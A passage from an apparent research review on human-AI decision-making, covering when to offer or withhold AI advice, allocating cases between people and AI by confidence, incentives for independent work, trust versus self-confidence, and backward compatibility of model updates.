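Nargund and colleagues tried to predict a related decision from richer signals. Before each move in their chess task, players could swap roles with the AI. An early version of the paper, *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, described swapping as moving between higher and lower levels of control. However, the player and the AI shared every move, so swapping wasn't a simple choice between accepting guidance and delegating.

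The researchers trained a model on the board position, the clock, earlier choices and the player's eye movements, then tested it on other players. It flagged 56% of the moments that led to a switch, and half of its flags were false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.53 with data from 20 players, down from 0.65 in the early version with eight.

Most of the useful information came from the board position. On a measure where random guessing would score 0.39, the full model scored 0.56, a model using only the board position scored 0.51, and a model using only eye movements and time scored 0.42. Eye tracking therefore seems a poor basis for deciding when to help in this task.

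Predicting what users want is also different from predicting what would help them. After switching roles, players made moves that lost about 79 hundredths of a pawn on average, compared with 60 when they kept the same role. Players may have switched when they were already in difficulty, so switching may not have caused the worse moves. Still, a system that learned to copy these switches could copy poor decisions.

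### What happens when a system withholds advice

The selective policies described so far aim to improve the current decision, but withholding advice may also change how people treat later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using eight personal-finance decisions. For each decision, the 455 participants in the analysis chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they were right.

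One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial, and on two of the first six decisions they saw only "No advice available." The researchers had actually picked those two decisions at random. Because they made sure that all the advice in both groups was sound, a more accurate adviser could not explain any differences between the groups on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

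The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their financial skill highest, acceptance on the last two decisions was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with selective advice. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with selective advice, a drop that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy on their first answers did not predict how they responded.

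Selective advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, experts given constant advice accepted it less often later in the session (41.4%) than early on (56.7%). Acceptance did not fall among those given selective advice (60.6% early and 67.2% later). In an exploratory analysis, the selective-advice group's final answers were also more often right.

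Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort, because confident people have fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. Self-rated experts did report less effort with selective advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance. Another possible cause is that two recommendations to choose a different but equally good option annoyed confident people in the constant-advice group. The number of disagreements they encountered did not predict their later acceptance, which counts against this explanation, but the group was small.

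Noti and Chen also found that people followed advice more when it was rare. Among participants who saw advice at random times, those who happened to see less of it responded to it more strongly. Noti and Chen suggest that people may value scarce advice more, but Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that selective advice made self-rated experts more confident in the AI's recommendations.

Users may also treat missing advice as a sign that their answer is right. With Noti and Chen's policy, they would often be mistaken. The algorithm was more accurate than the person in 37.5% of cases, the policy showed its estimate in 37.0%, and the choice to show or withhold it was correct in 74.1%. These figures imply that the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's in about one in five of the cases where the policy withheld it. Even a perfect policy would withhold advice when the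 person and the algorithm were equally wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much harm this misunderstanding would do, because participants could not revise their answer when no advice appeared.

Wolczynski and colleagues recommend that designers explain what the absence of advice means. But their own instructions were clear and favourable, and acceptance still did not rise among people with less confidence in their skill.

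### Errors about the user and about the agent

A policy fitted to the average person may suit few people. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) criticises models of a single typical user and infers several types of user from limited records of their decisions. Wolczynski and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, likewise argue that selective advice must fit the individual expert and account for the time and effort it requires of them. In the finance experiment, the same pattern of withheld advice affected confident and less confident people differently, which supports this view.

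Defenders can reply that the system may not need much information. Noti and Chen's policy was trained on data from other people, yet it worked for new participants when the only information it had about them was their estimate for the current case. Asking for the user's answer first can also bring in information the system lacks. The doctor in the earlier example, who knows that a patient isn't taking prescribed drugs, may give an unusual first forecast, and a policy could learn to withhold advice in such cases. But the user must then do the whole task before getting help, which removes most of the benefit of delegation.

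An agent's mistakes about its reliability may be more dangerous. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on a group of cases where it is right only 60% of the time. With Bansal and colleagues' payoffs, accepting its answers earns 0.2 per case, while working alone earns 0.5. The high confidence also gives the user no reason to check, as with the trivia agent that gave "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. Bansal and colleagues warn that trusting confident answers without further thought can be dangerous in real settings, because AI can fail in unexpected ways when conditions change.

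A system can instead learn from actual results when to give advice, as Noti and Chen's does. If a model has been overconfident on some kind of case, the system can learn to withhold the model's advice there. This does not protect users from new kinds of failure, and it requires many past cases with known answers, much as teaching does.

### The user's wish for control

People may resist a system that decides for them even if it chooses well. People who played a puzzle without AI said they would want to make over 80% of the moves themselves to feel a sense of accomplishment. Ten of the 12 who planned their moves systematically preferred help on request. Five of the nine who relied on trial and error preferred help triggered by failed attempts.

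A system that decides when to help can still leave users some control. The timer group liked being able to set when the AI would step in and how many moves it would make. Nargund and colleagues suggest using predictions to offer a change of role at the right moment instead of imposing it. Users would still decide, but only when the system predicts that the decision matters.

Two players with the button said the AI should step in when they were struggling, and one with the timer wanted a button. A system could offer help at moments it selects and let users request it at any other time, but no group in the puzzle experiment had both.

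## The view that people should not be left to choose case by case

The approaches described so far leave the final decision on each case to the user. A stricter approach settles in advance who decides. An organisation can give every case to the AI, give every case to people, or divide the cases by a rule. For example, a rule might give the AI the cases where its confidence is high and give people the rest.

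### When a fixed rule does better

A blanket policy beats a standing option to use the agent when the user's imperfect choices lose more than perfect choices would gain over that policy:

regret > value of knowing

In the earlier example with easy and hard rounds, the value of knowing is 10 points (80% success compared with 70%). A user with 7 points of regret should therefore keep the option, but a user who chooses at random whether to use the AI has 12.5 points of regret and should give it up.

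When either the person or the AI is better almost everywhere, a few bad choices are enough to cancel the benefit of choosing case by case. Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate than the person on 95% of cases and 10 points less accurate on the other 5%. Choosing perfectly then raises overall accuracy by only half a point compared with always using the AI. A user who correctly declines help on all of the 5% loses that half point by also declining it on one in 19 of the other cases.

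People often reject good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The AI was right 80% of the time, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. Trained tutors scored 70% without AI and between 70% and 73% with it, depending on how the AI explained its answers. Other participants scored 71% without AI and between 74% and 77% with it. The tutors often overrode correct advice, although they also accepted wrong advice less often.

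*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists had similar trouble. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best design assigns each case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

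### What the pooled experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from the meta-analysis whose studies Berger and colleagues re-examined, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

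| Results included | Team compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Human alone | +0.64 |
| All | Better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | Better of human and AI | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | Better of human and AI | +0.19 |
| AI stronger than human | Better of human and AI | −0.54 |
| Human stronger than AI | Better of human and AI | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams did better on creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended, than on decision tasks, in which they pick from a fixed set of options. That difference is statistically significant, but only 34 results covered creation, so the teams' gain over the better partner on those tasks could be due to chance.

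The benefit of letting people choose case by case can depend on whether people or the AI are better at the task, as two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues' experiment show. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%, so giving every review to the AI would have gained 4 points over the team. On birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Even the better blanket policy, giving every bird to people, would have lost 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

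Vaccaro and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than the view in this section. They accept that either the person or the AI alone would have done better on average, on the measures researchers chose. But they don't think combining people and AI is a bad idea, and they call for better ways to do it, such as giving each the parts of a task it does best. They also point out that people may be worth including where they can prevent rare but very serious errors. Only three of the experiments divided subtasks in advance. Those teams beat the better of the person or AI alone by 0.22 on average, but with only four results, the uncertainty range runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

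The overall pattern is the same with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, teams again did worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). Teams that divided the labour did better than teams that did not, though their experiments may also have differed in other ways.

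### Dividing the cases by confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) directly tested a division of cases between people and an AI. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up online. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave each statement a probability x of being true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. An AI deciding alone picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

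In the first stage, 1,501 people saw x for every statement. From their answers the researchers estimated V(x), the chance that a person who sees x answers correctly. The AI should decide alone wherever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

At x = 0.5 the AI can only guess, whereas people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had simply followed the AI. The best rule therefore gives those statements to the AI and the ones in between to people. New participants then tried several arrangements:

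| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's assessment every time | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI did better than constant advice and better than the AI alone, and both differences are probably not due to chance. Almost all the gain came from the division itself, since showing people the AI's assessment on their share added only 0.2 points. People also spent less time when they decided their share unaided, about 16 seconds per statement averaged over all statements, compared with 45 seconds under constant advice.

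*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from the same idea. The 952 test questions covered science, long texts, factual claims and deception, among other subjects. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from a few people was right 49.9% of the time. The best confidence rules reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

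People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so there was more to gain. The rules couldn't identify those questions because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues looked more closely at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's top two answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. On the 46 questions the AI had got right, accuracy rose by 17.4 points, or about eight more correct answers. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about four more correct answers, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and they did find that people fixed on the first suggestion even when the second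 was correct. The result shows that this kind of help is poor at exposing the AI's mistakes, but accuracy did not fall in either group.

They also had GPT-5-mini break each question into subtasks, and people answered those on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 points on low-confidence questions about long texts but did not change on questions about deception. For the deception questions, the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These figures are rough because each source had only about 15 questions on average.

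### What a fixed rule has to know

Most of this evidence comes from people who had no real option to decline the AI's help. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and most experiments showed the advice on every case. People in the fact-checking experiment also didn't choose when to consult the AI. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against constant advice than against optional assistance. But they don't show that making the advice optional would have helped. In the face-matching experiment described at the start, people who chose when to see the advice were about as accurate overall as people who always saw it.

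A fixed rule also requires someone to know where the error boundary lies. The meta-analysis compares each team with the better party, but the researchers learned which party was better only by scoring the answers. Similarly, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can measure complementarity only afterwards, so it does not tell someone facing a new case whom to rely on. If an organisation chose the wrong party and gave every bird to the AI, it would score 73%, 17 points below the team.

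Defenders of fixed rules can answer, as supporters of teaching do, that an organisation needs to find the boundary between helpful and harmful AI assistance only once for everyone. This works for fact-checking, where the researchers had 45,030 human judgements and an AI whose confidence was informative. It doesn't work for the deception questions, because although the researchers knew the right answers there too, they could not base a rule on the AI's confidence.

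Even a rule based on good measurements leaves out information that only the person handling the case has. Ferrario and colleagues add that average accuracy can hide higher error rates for some groups of people, and that organisations may need someone to be accountable for a decision. A rule that sends most cases to the AI may also leave people with too little practice to handle the rest.

### Paying people to solve cases themselves

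People may also choose badly because choosing well doesn't pay. Accepting a less reliable answer to save effort can be sensible for the person, as in Bansal and colleagues' model, but it costs their employer accuracy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, propose a bonus θ for solving a case oneself and getting it right. With a as the person's chance of being right, λ as the cost of effort, and G and L as the gain and loss, the person should accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right is at least

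a + (θa − λ)/(G + L)

Without a bonus, this threshold is lower than a. A bonus of θ = λ/a makes the two equal. For example, if solving a case takes effort worth 3 pence to a person who is right 75% of the time, the bonus should be 4 pence.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. All three groups could earn the same maximum amount from their answers.

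| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted AI's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy where people are stronger | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p if solved oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p if solved oneself when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

With the flat bonus, people often chose to solve an image themselves but then entered the AI's answer. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted that they entered the AI's answer for the money. The targeted bonus worked better, and accuracy rose most on the images where people were stronger than the AI.

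The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations overall and 0.25 on the images where people were stronger, and groups of 60 are normally too small to detect either. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they gave about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus (average accuracy multiplied by the average number of images).

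A targeted bonus needs much the same information as a fixed division, because the AI's confidence determines which cases qualify for the bonus. Unlike a fixed division, it lets people act on what they know about a case when the AI's confidence is misleading.

### How the balance moves as agents improve

In theory, the case for automation grows as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* compares a person alone, an AI alone and a person with AI advice as the AI gets stronger. If the AI draws mostly on information the person lacks, its advice helps even when it is weak. If their information overlaps moderately, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while advice from a stronger one improves them. Either way, a strong enough AI should eventually decide alone, unless people also get better at using its advice. But the model does not cover using different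 arrangements for different cases.

In an August 2026 revision of the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access. They assumed people would respond to a given probability as they had before.

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's assessment every time | 74.1% | 83.0% |
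| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, the benefit of dividing the cases, compared with letting the AI decide them all, falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Constant advice goes from slightly better than the AI alone to 3.4 points worse. People would still decide about one case in seven, but on most of those they would be only slightly more accurate than the AI. Even the 0.4-point benefit is uncertain, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

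A rule based on the agent's confidence can adjust by itself as the agent improves, if the agent's stated confidence stays accurate. A rule based on subject or type of case requires someone to measure the performance of both the person and the agent again after each update. The estimates for fact-checking give all errors equal weight. Where a few of the agent's remaining errors could do serious harm, it may be worth keeping a person who can recognise them, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. A confidence rule would send those cases to a person only if the agent were unsure about them.

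## Whether people choose by the agent's reliability or by their own confidence

To choose well, a user has to compare how likely the agent is to be right with how likely they are to be right alone, and they can misjudge either. Suppose an agent is right on 80% of cases and a person on 70%, but the person believes they are right on 85%. The person declines the agent's help and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy. Telling them their own accuracy might change their decision, but telling them the agent's would not, because 80% is still below 85%.

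This question matters more for some of the four views than for others. Experience and teaching work largely by improving the user's mental model of the agent, so they will achieve little if people choose mainly by self-confidence. A system that decides when to offer advice has a similar problem, because confident users may reject the advice. A fixed rule works regardless of how confident users are in themselves.

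People can sometimes choose well by following their own confidence. In the earlier example with easy and hard rounds, the AI did better than the person only on the hard ones, so someone who asked for help whenever a round felt hard would choose perfectly without knowing where the AI fails. The same habit would be useless in the assembly-line game, because players had no skill at spotting defects.

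### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray studied these choices in the early 1990s with a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. In the procedure Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally in either mode. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

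Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the plant. In the first, a fault affected trust over several later trials. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the automation. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarise Lee and Moray as finding that people often go without automation when their confidence in doing the task exceeds their trust in the machine.

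Lee predicted operators' use of the automation with a time-series model, which uses the order of measurements over time to predict how a quantity changes. The model combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's bias in using the automation. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on which of the three automatic controllers it described. The model also described operators' behaviour in a third experiment with different faults, where their biases corresponded to their general attitudes to automation.

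These impressive percentages do not show how much trust and self-confidence contributed, because the model also included the biases. Dzindolet and colleagues note that some participants tended to use manual control and others automation, and that they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. If so, lasting differences between operators may explain much of the model's success. Someone who uses manual control out of habit may keep using it even after learning that the automation has improved.

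### An imperfect tracker that people used readily

McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, found much less reluctance. Participants followed several moving targets, such as ships, on a display. At regular intervals they received a new list of signals and had to decide which came from known targets, which came from new ones and which were noise. They could update each target's position themselves or assign the target to an automatic tracker, and they could take it back at any time.

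The first experiment varied the tracker from useless to very reliable. People used it more as it became more reliable, but how much they used it also depended on how well they could do the task by hand. Everyone used the tracker at least a little, even when it was only one level above useless.

The second experiment varied the number of targets. With more targets, most participants kept assigning them to the tracker whether its reliability was high or moderate. With fewer targets, some participants who had started with the less reliable version used the tracker less.

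McFadden and colleagues suggest that people used this tracker more readily than earlier studies would predict because the task was difficult and because participants kept final control and could handle any target the tracker lost. Both reasons fit the decision rule. A person with too many targets to follow does badly alone, which lowers the break-even reliability, and being able to recover a lost target reduces the damage from an error. It can therefore be sensible to ignore the difference between a good tracker and a moderate one if both are better than working alone. But people have to notice an error to recover from it, and when the tracker was reliable, some participants missed its mistakes despite having feedback and enough time to correct them.

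Some reluctance to use automation is rational. McFadden and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirlik in which people flew a simulated helicopter while entering commands for four others. None of them used the autopilot to free up time for the commands, probably in part because switching it on usually took longer than entering part of a command. McFadden and colleagues also describe an experiment by Morris and colleagues in which people made a less sensible choice. An aid for identifying targets did better than people in open water but worse in narrow channels. Teams did better when the system decided whether a person or the aid should identify the targets, but most participants preferred to decide for themselves.

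### Knowing that the aid is better and still declining it

Beck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, and each requires a different remedy. In a recognition error, the person doesn't notice the choice, so someone has to point it out. In an appraisal error, the person misjudges an option and needs better information. The overconfident person in the opening example needs information about their own accuracy. In an action error, the person knowingly takes the worse option, so information about the agent or themselves is not enough.

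A series of experiments with photographs of terrain comes close to isolating action errors. In one set of these studies, described by Dzindolet and colleagues, students saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each judgement they saw an automated aid's decision. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. They then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials. Each correct decision earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons.

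Even after learning that the aid was far better than they were, 81% of students chose their own decisions over the aid's. In a related study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. The students had just seen figures for the aid's overall accuracy, so ignorance of it can't easily explain these choices.

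Appraisal errors could still explain some of the choices. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they chose as they did because they did not trust the aid as much as themselves. Some of them may have doubted the figures or expected to improve. The stakes were also low. A student who was right on 80% of slides, with an aid that was right on 90%, would expect to lose only one correct answer in ten, or 50 cents, by choosing their own decisions. Some students may have been willing to accept that small loss to be judged on their own work.

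People relied on the aid too little when they chose whose answers to use, but in a similar study where they saw its verdict before answering, they relied on it too much. They were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they were more likely to follow a bad verdict than to reject a good one. This pattern held in all three groups, whose aids were 60%, 75% and 90% accurate.

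In 2007 Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tested remedies in a similar target-detection task. They used feedback about past performance to reduce appraisal errors, and scenario training to reduce action errors, which they now called intent errors. Together, these reduced the bias towards relying on oneself. This supports teaching, but the lessons have to cover both the information and how to act on it.

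Beck and colleagues (2009) examined whether people decline automation because they are competing with it. All participants learned how many errors each option had made. Some then chose between their own performance and the machine's, while others chose between another person's performance and the machine's. Those choosing between themselves and the machine were more likely to reject a better machine and less likely to rely on a worse one. Personal investment seems to affect the choice even when people know the error counts, although people may also be more optimistic about their own future performance than about a stranger's.

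### Trust, difficulty and perceived workload

If people mainly chose by how reliable they thought the agent was, those who trusted it more should use it more. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviewed 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used or followed automation. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average given as 0.15 in the review's results and 0.13 in its discussion, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences between people in how much they relied on automation. The three correlations from the pasteurisation plant were all slightly negative.

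The review also found that people's trust and use both tended to rise when experimenters made automation more reliable, so a weak correlation between trust and use does not mean that reliability has little effect. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. However, most of the studies it reviewed measured whether people agreed with automation that was always present.

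Patton then ran three experiments in which people could turn the automation on or off. In the first, 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up while matching package codes. They could turn on an alert for full trucks, which was right for 13 trucks in 15. When the codes were harder to match, students dispatched fewer trucks correctly (57% compared with 63%), but they were no more likely to turn the alert on. Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand did not fall significantly either. Students who never used the alert trusted it less and were more confident in themselves than those who used it.

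Students who had first done the task by hand chose the alert more often than those who had started with the alert. The difference between their trust and their self-confidence did not explain this. Patton suggests that working by hand first made the benefit of the alert more obvious. If so, practice without an agent may help people decide when to use one.

In the second experiment, 50 people tried to identify a hostile ship among five to 20 ships by the way it moved. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. People turned it on in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% with 20, although use did not differ significantly across the four numbers of ships. The aid was less reliable with more ships, highlighting the hostile one 89% of the time among five and 62% among 20. People who used it more when there were more ships were therefore not following its reliability.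 They may still have chosen sensibly, because they also did worse without the aid when there were more ships.

However, people who were less accurate without the aid were no more likely to use it. Across people, the correlation between accuracy without the aid and how often they used it was 0.007.

The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and asked about difficulty, workload, trust and self-confidence at each stage:

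| Number of ships | Use of the aid | Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 2.37 | −0.11 |
| 15 | 78% | 4.06 | 0.97 |
| 28 | 83% | 4.29 | 1.18 |

All these measures rise together, so the table alone cannot show which of them affects use. Patton tried to change perceived difficulty separately by showing people either two or 28 ships before they saw 15, but both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult. In a regression that included all the measures, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, while perceived workload, perceived difficulty and trust did not. The regression therefore does not support Patton's abstract, which lists perceived workload as an influence on use.

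Self-confidence predicted use better than trust did, but only weakly. Its correlation with use was −0.28, compared with 0.12 for trust. The difference between the two correlated at 0.32, which accounts for only about 10% of the variance. The contrast with Lee's model is less surprising given that Lee followed the same operators over time and included their individual biases, while these correlations pool ratings from different people.

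Patton's experiments give limited evidence on whether people choose by the automation's reliability or by their own confidence. Patton never varied the reliability independently of the task, so people had little chance to respond to it. Participants also rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so the choice may have affected the ratings.

### Requests for advice from generative AI

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, avoided the timing problem by asking about confidence before offering advice. In their first study, 200 people in the United States planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then press a button for the AI's advice, which the researchers had generated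 in advance so that everyone saw the same text.

The 200 participants requested advice for 81% of events; 126 of them requested it every time, and 16 never did. Confidence in the AI and self-confidence predicted requests about equally strongly. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five.

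Participants probably requested advice so often because they waited only two seconds for it and could ignore it. Under those conditions, asking is reasonable even for someone who doubts the AI, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of whether people would let an AI act for them.

Asking the AI for advice had mixed results. Plans covered 55% of the steps in a model answer when people had asked for advice and 27% when they had not. But the researchers had removed one important step from the advice, and only 15% of plans made with advice included that step, compared with 30% of plans made without advice. People chose whether to ask, so those who declined may have been better at noticing what a plan needs.

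The study also supports the concern about Patton's ratings, because self-confidence rose more among people who declined advice, and confidence in the AI rose more among those who requested it. In a second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Ratings taken after a choice may therefore make the link between confidence and use look stronger or weaker than it is.

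In other experiments, beliefs about the agent played a larger role. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people decided whether to accept a simulated AI's output on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted their choices better than their self-confidence did. According to the abstract, self-confidence reduced use even among people with the same belief about the AI, but according to the introduction, it did not predict use once beliefs were taken into account. Gor and colleagues likewise found that in the trivia tournament, an agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it.

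These results are easier to reconcile if the relative influence of reliability and self-confidence depends on which of them varies. Biswas and colleagues gave the AI a different accuracy on each task, and the tournament's agents ranged from poor to good, so users had clear differences to respond to. In Patton's first experiment the alert was equally reliable throughout, so self-confidence was one of the few things that could distinguish users from non-users. McFadden and colleagues found effects of both reliability and manual ability. So people do respond to the agent's reliability, and better information about it should help some of them.

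Confidence can still lead people to reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases in which one of 27 participants disagreed with an AI. Each additional point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the effect was not merely due to confident people being right more often. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their competence tended to under-rely on AI. It also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people with more accurate self-confidence relied on AI more rationally. Both findings suggest that users should be told about their own performance as well as the agent's.

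### An experiment to separate ignorance from unwillingness

When someone declines to use an agent that performs better than they do, the choice alone doesn't show whether they underrate the agent, overrate themselves or would rather not use it. An experiment could separate these explanations by recording what people believe about the agent and themselves, then changing one belief at a time.

Participants would first do some tasks alone and watch the agent do others, including situations that it handles badly. For each kind of situation, they would estimate the agent's accuracy and their own, and earn money for accurate estimates. The experimenter would then randomly assign them to learn the agent's true accuracy in each situation, their own, both or neither. Finally, they would estimate both figures again and choose between the agent and working alone, with money depending on the result.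 The explanations predict different responses in situations where the agent is better:

| Why the person declines a better agent | After learning the agent's accuracy | After learning their own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| They underrate the agent | Use rises | Little change |
| They overrate themselves | Little change | Use rises |
| They are unwilling to use it | Little change | Little change |

Some people will underrate the agent and overrate themselves, and may change their choice only after learning both figures. The second set of estimates is needed because people may not believe the figures. A student who sees the error counts and still thinks they are better than the aid makes an appraisal error, while one who accepts that the aid is better but still declines it makes an action error. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) covers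 part of this design by comparing how often people accept advice at different levels of self-confidence and stated AI accuracy.

The experimenter could also measure how strong the unwillingness to use the agent is. Suppose a participant estimates that the agent is right 90% of the time and that they themselves are right 80% of the time. By these estimates, working alone loses them an average of 10 cents per task if a correct answer earns $1, and $1 per task if it earns $10. Someone who works alone at the lower stakes but switches to the agent at the higher stakes is willing to give up 10 cents per task for independence, but not $1. The payment should depend only on whether the answer is right, because a bonus for using the agent would give people another reason to choose it, just as the bonuses for solving images oneself give people another reason to work alone.

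The experimenter could test whether competition with the machine is the cause by having some participants choose between the agent and another person who is as accurate as they are, as in the 2009 work. The test also needs situations in which the agent is worse. Someone unwilling to use the agent will decline it in those situations too and appear to have chosen well, so a low rate of over-reliance alone does not show that a person knows the agent's limits.

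## Whether a user's judgement of the agent stays accurate over time

A user who has correctly judged both the agent and their own skill may not stay right. A developer can replace the model behind the agent, which changes where it makes mistakes, and the user's skill can improve with practice or decline without it. Either change can turn a good pattern of use into a bad one without the user noticing.

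### When an update moves the agent's errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make wrong decisions about some of these patients.

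In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users' mental models, both here and in the longer paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measure it with a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose an old model is right on cases 1 to 8 out of ten. Two possible updates are each right on nine cases, but update A is wrong only on case 10 and update B only on case 1. A user has learned to accept the old model's answers on cases 1 to 8 and to decline the rest. With the assembly-line game's payoffs (+4 cents for accepting a right answer, −16 for a wrong one), the user earns:

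| Model | Right answers kept | Compatibility score | Earnings with the old habit | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | – | – | 32 cents | – |
| Update A | 8 of 8 | 1 | 32 cents | 36 cents |
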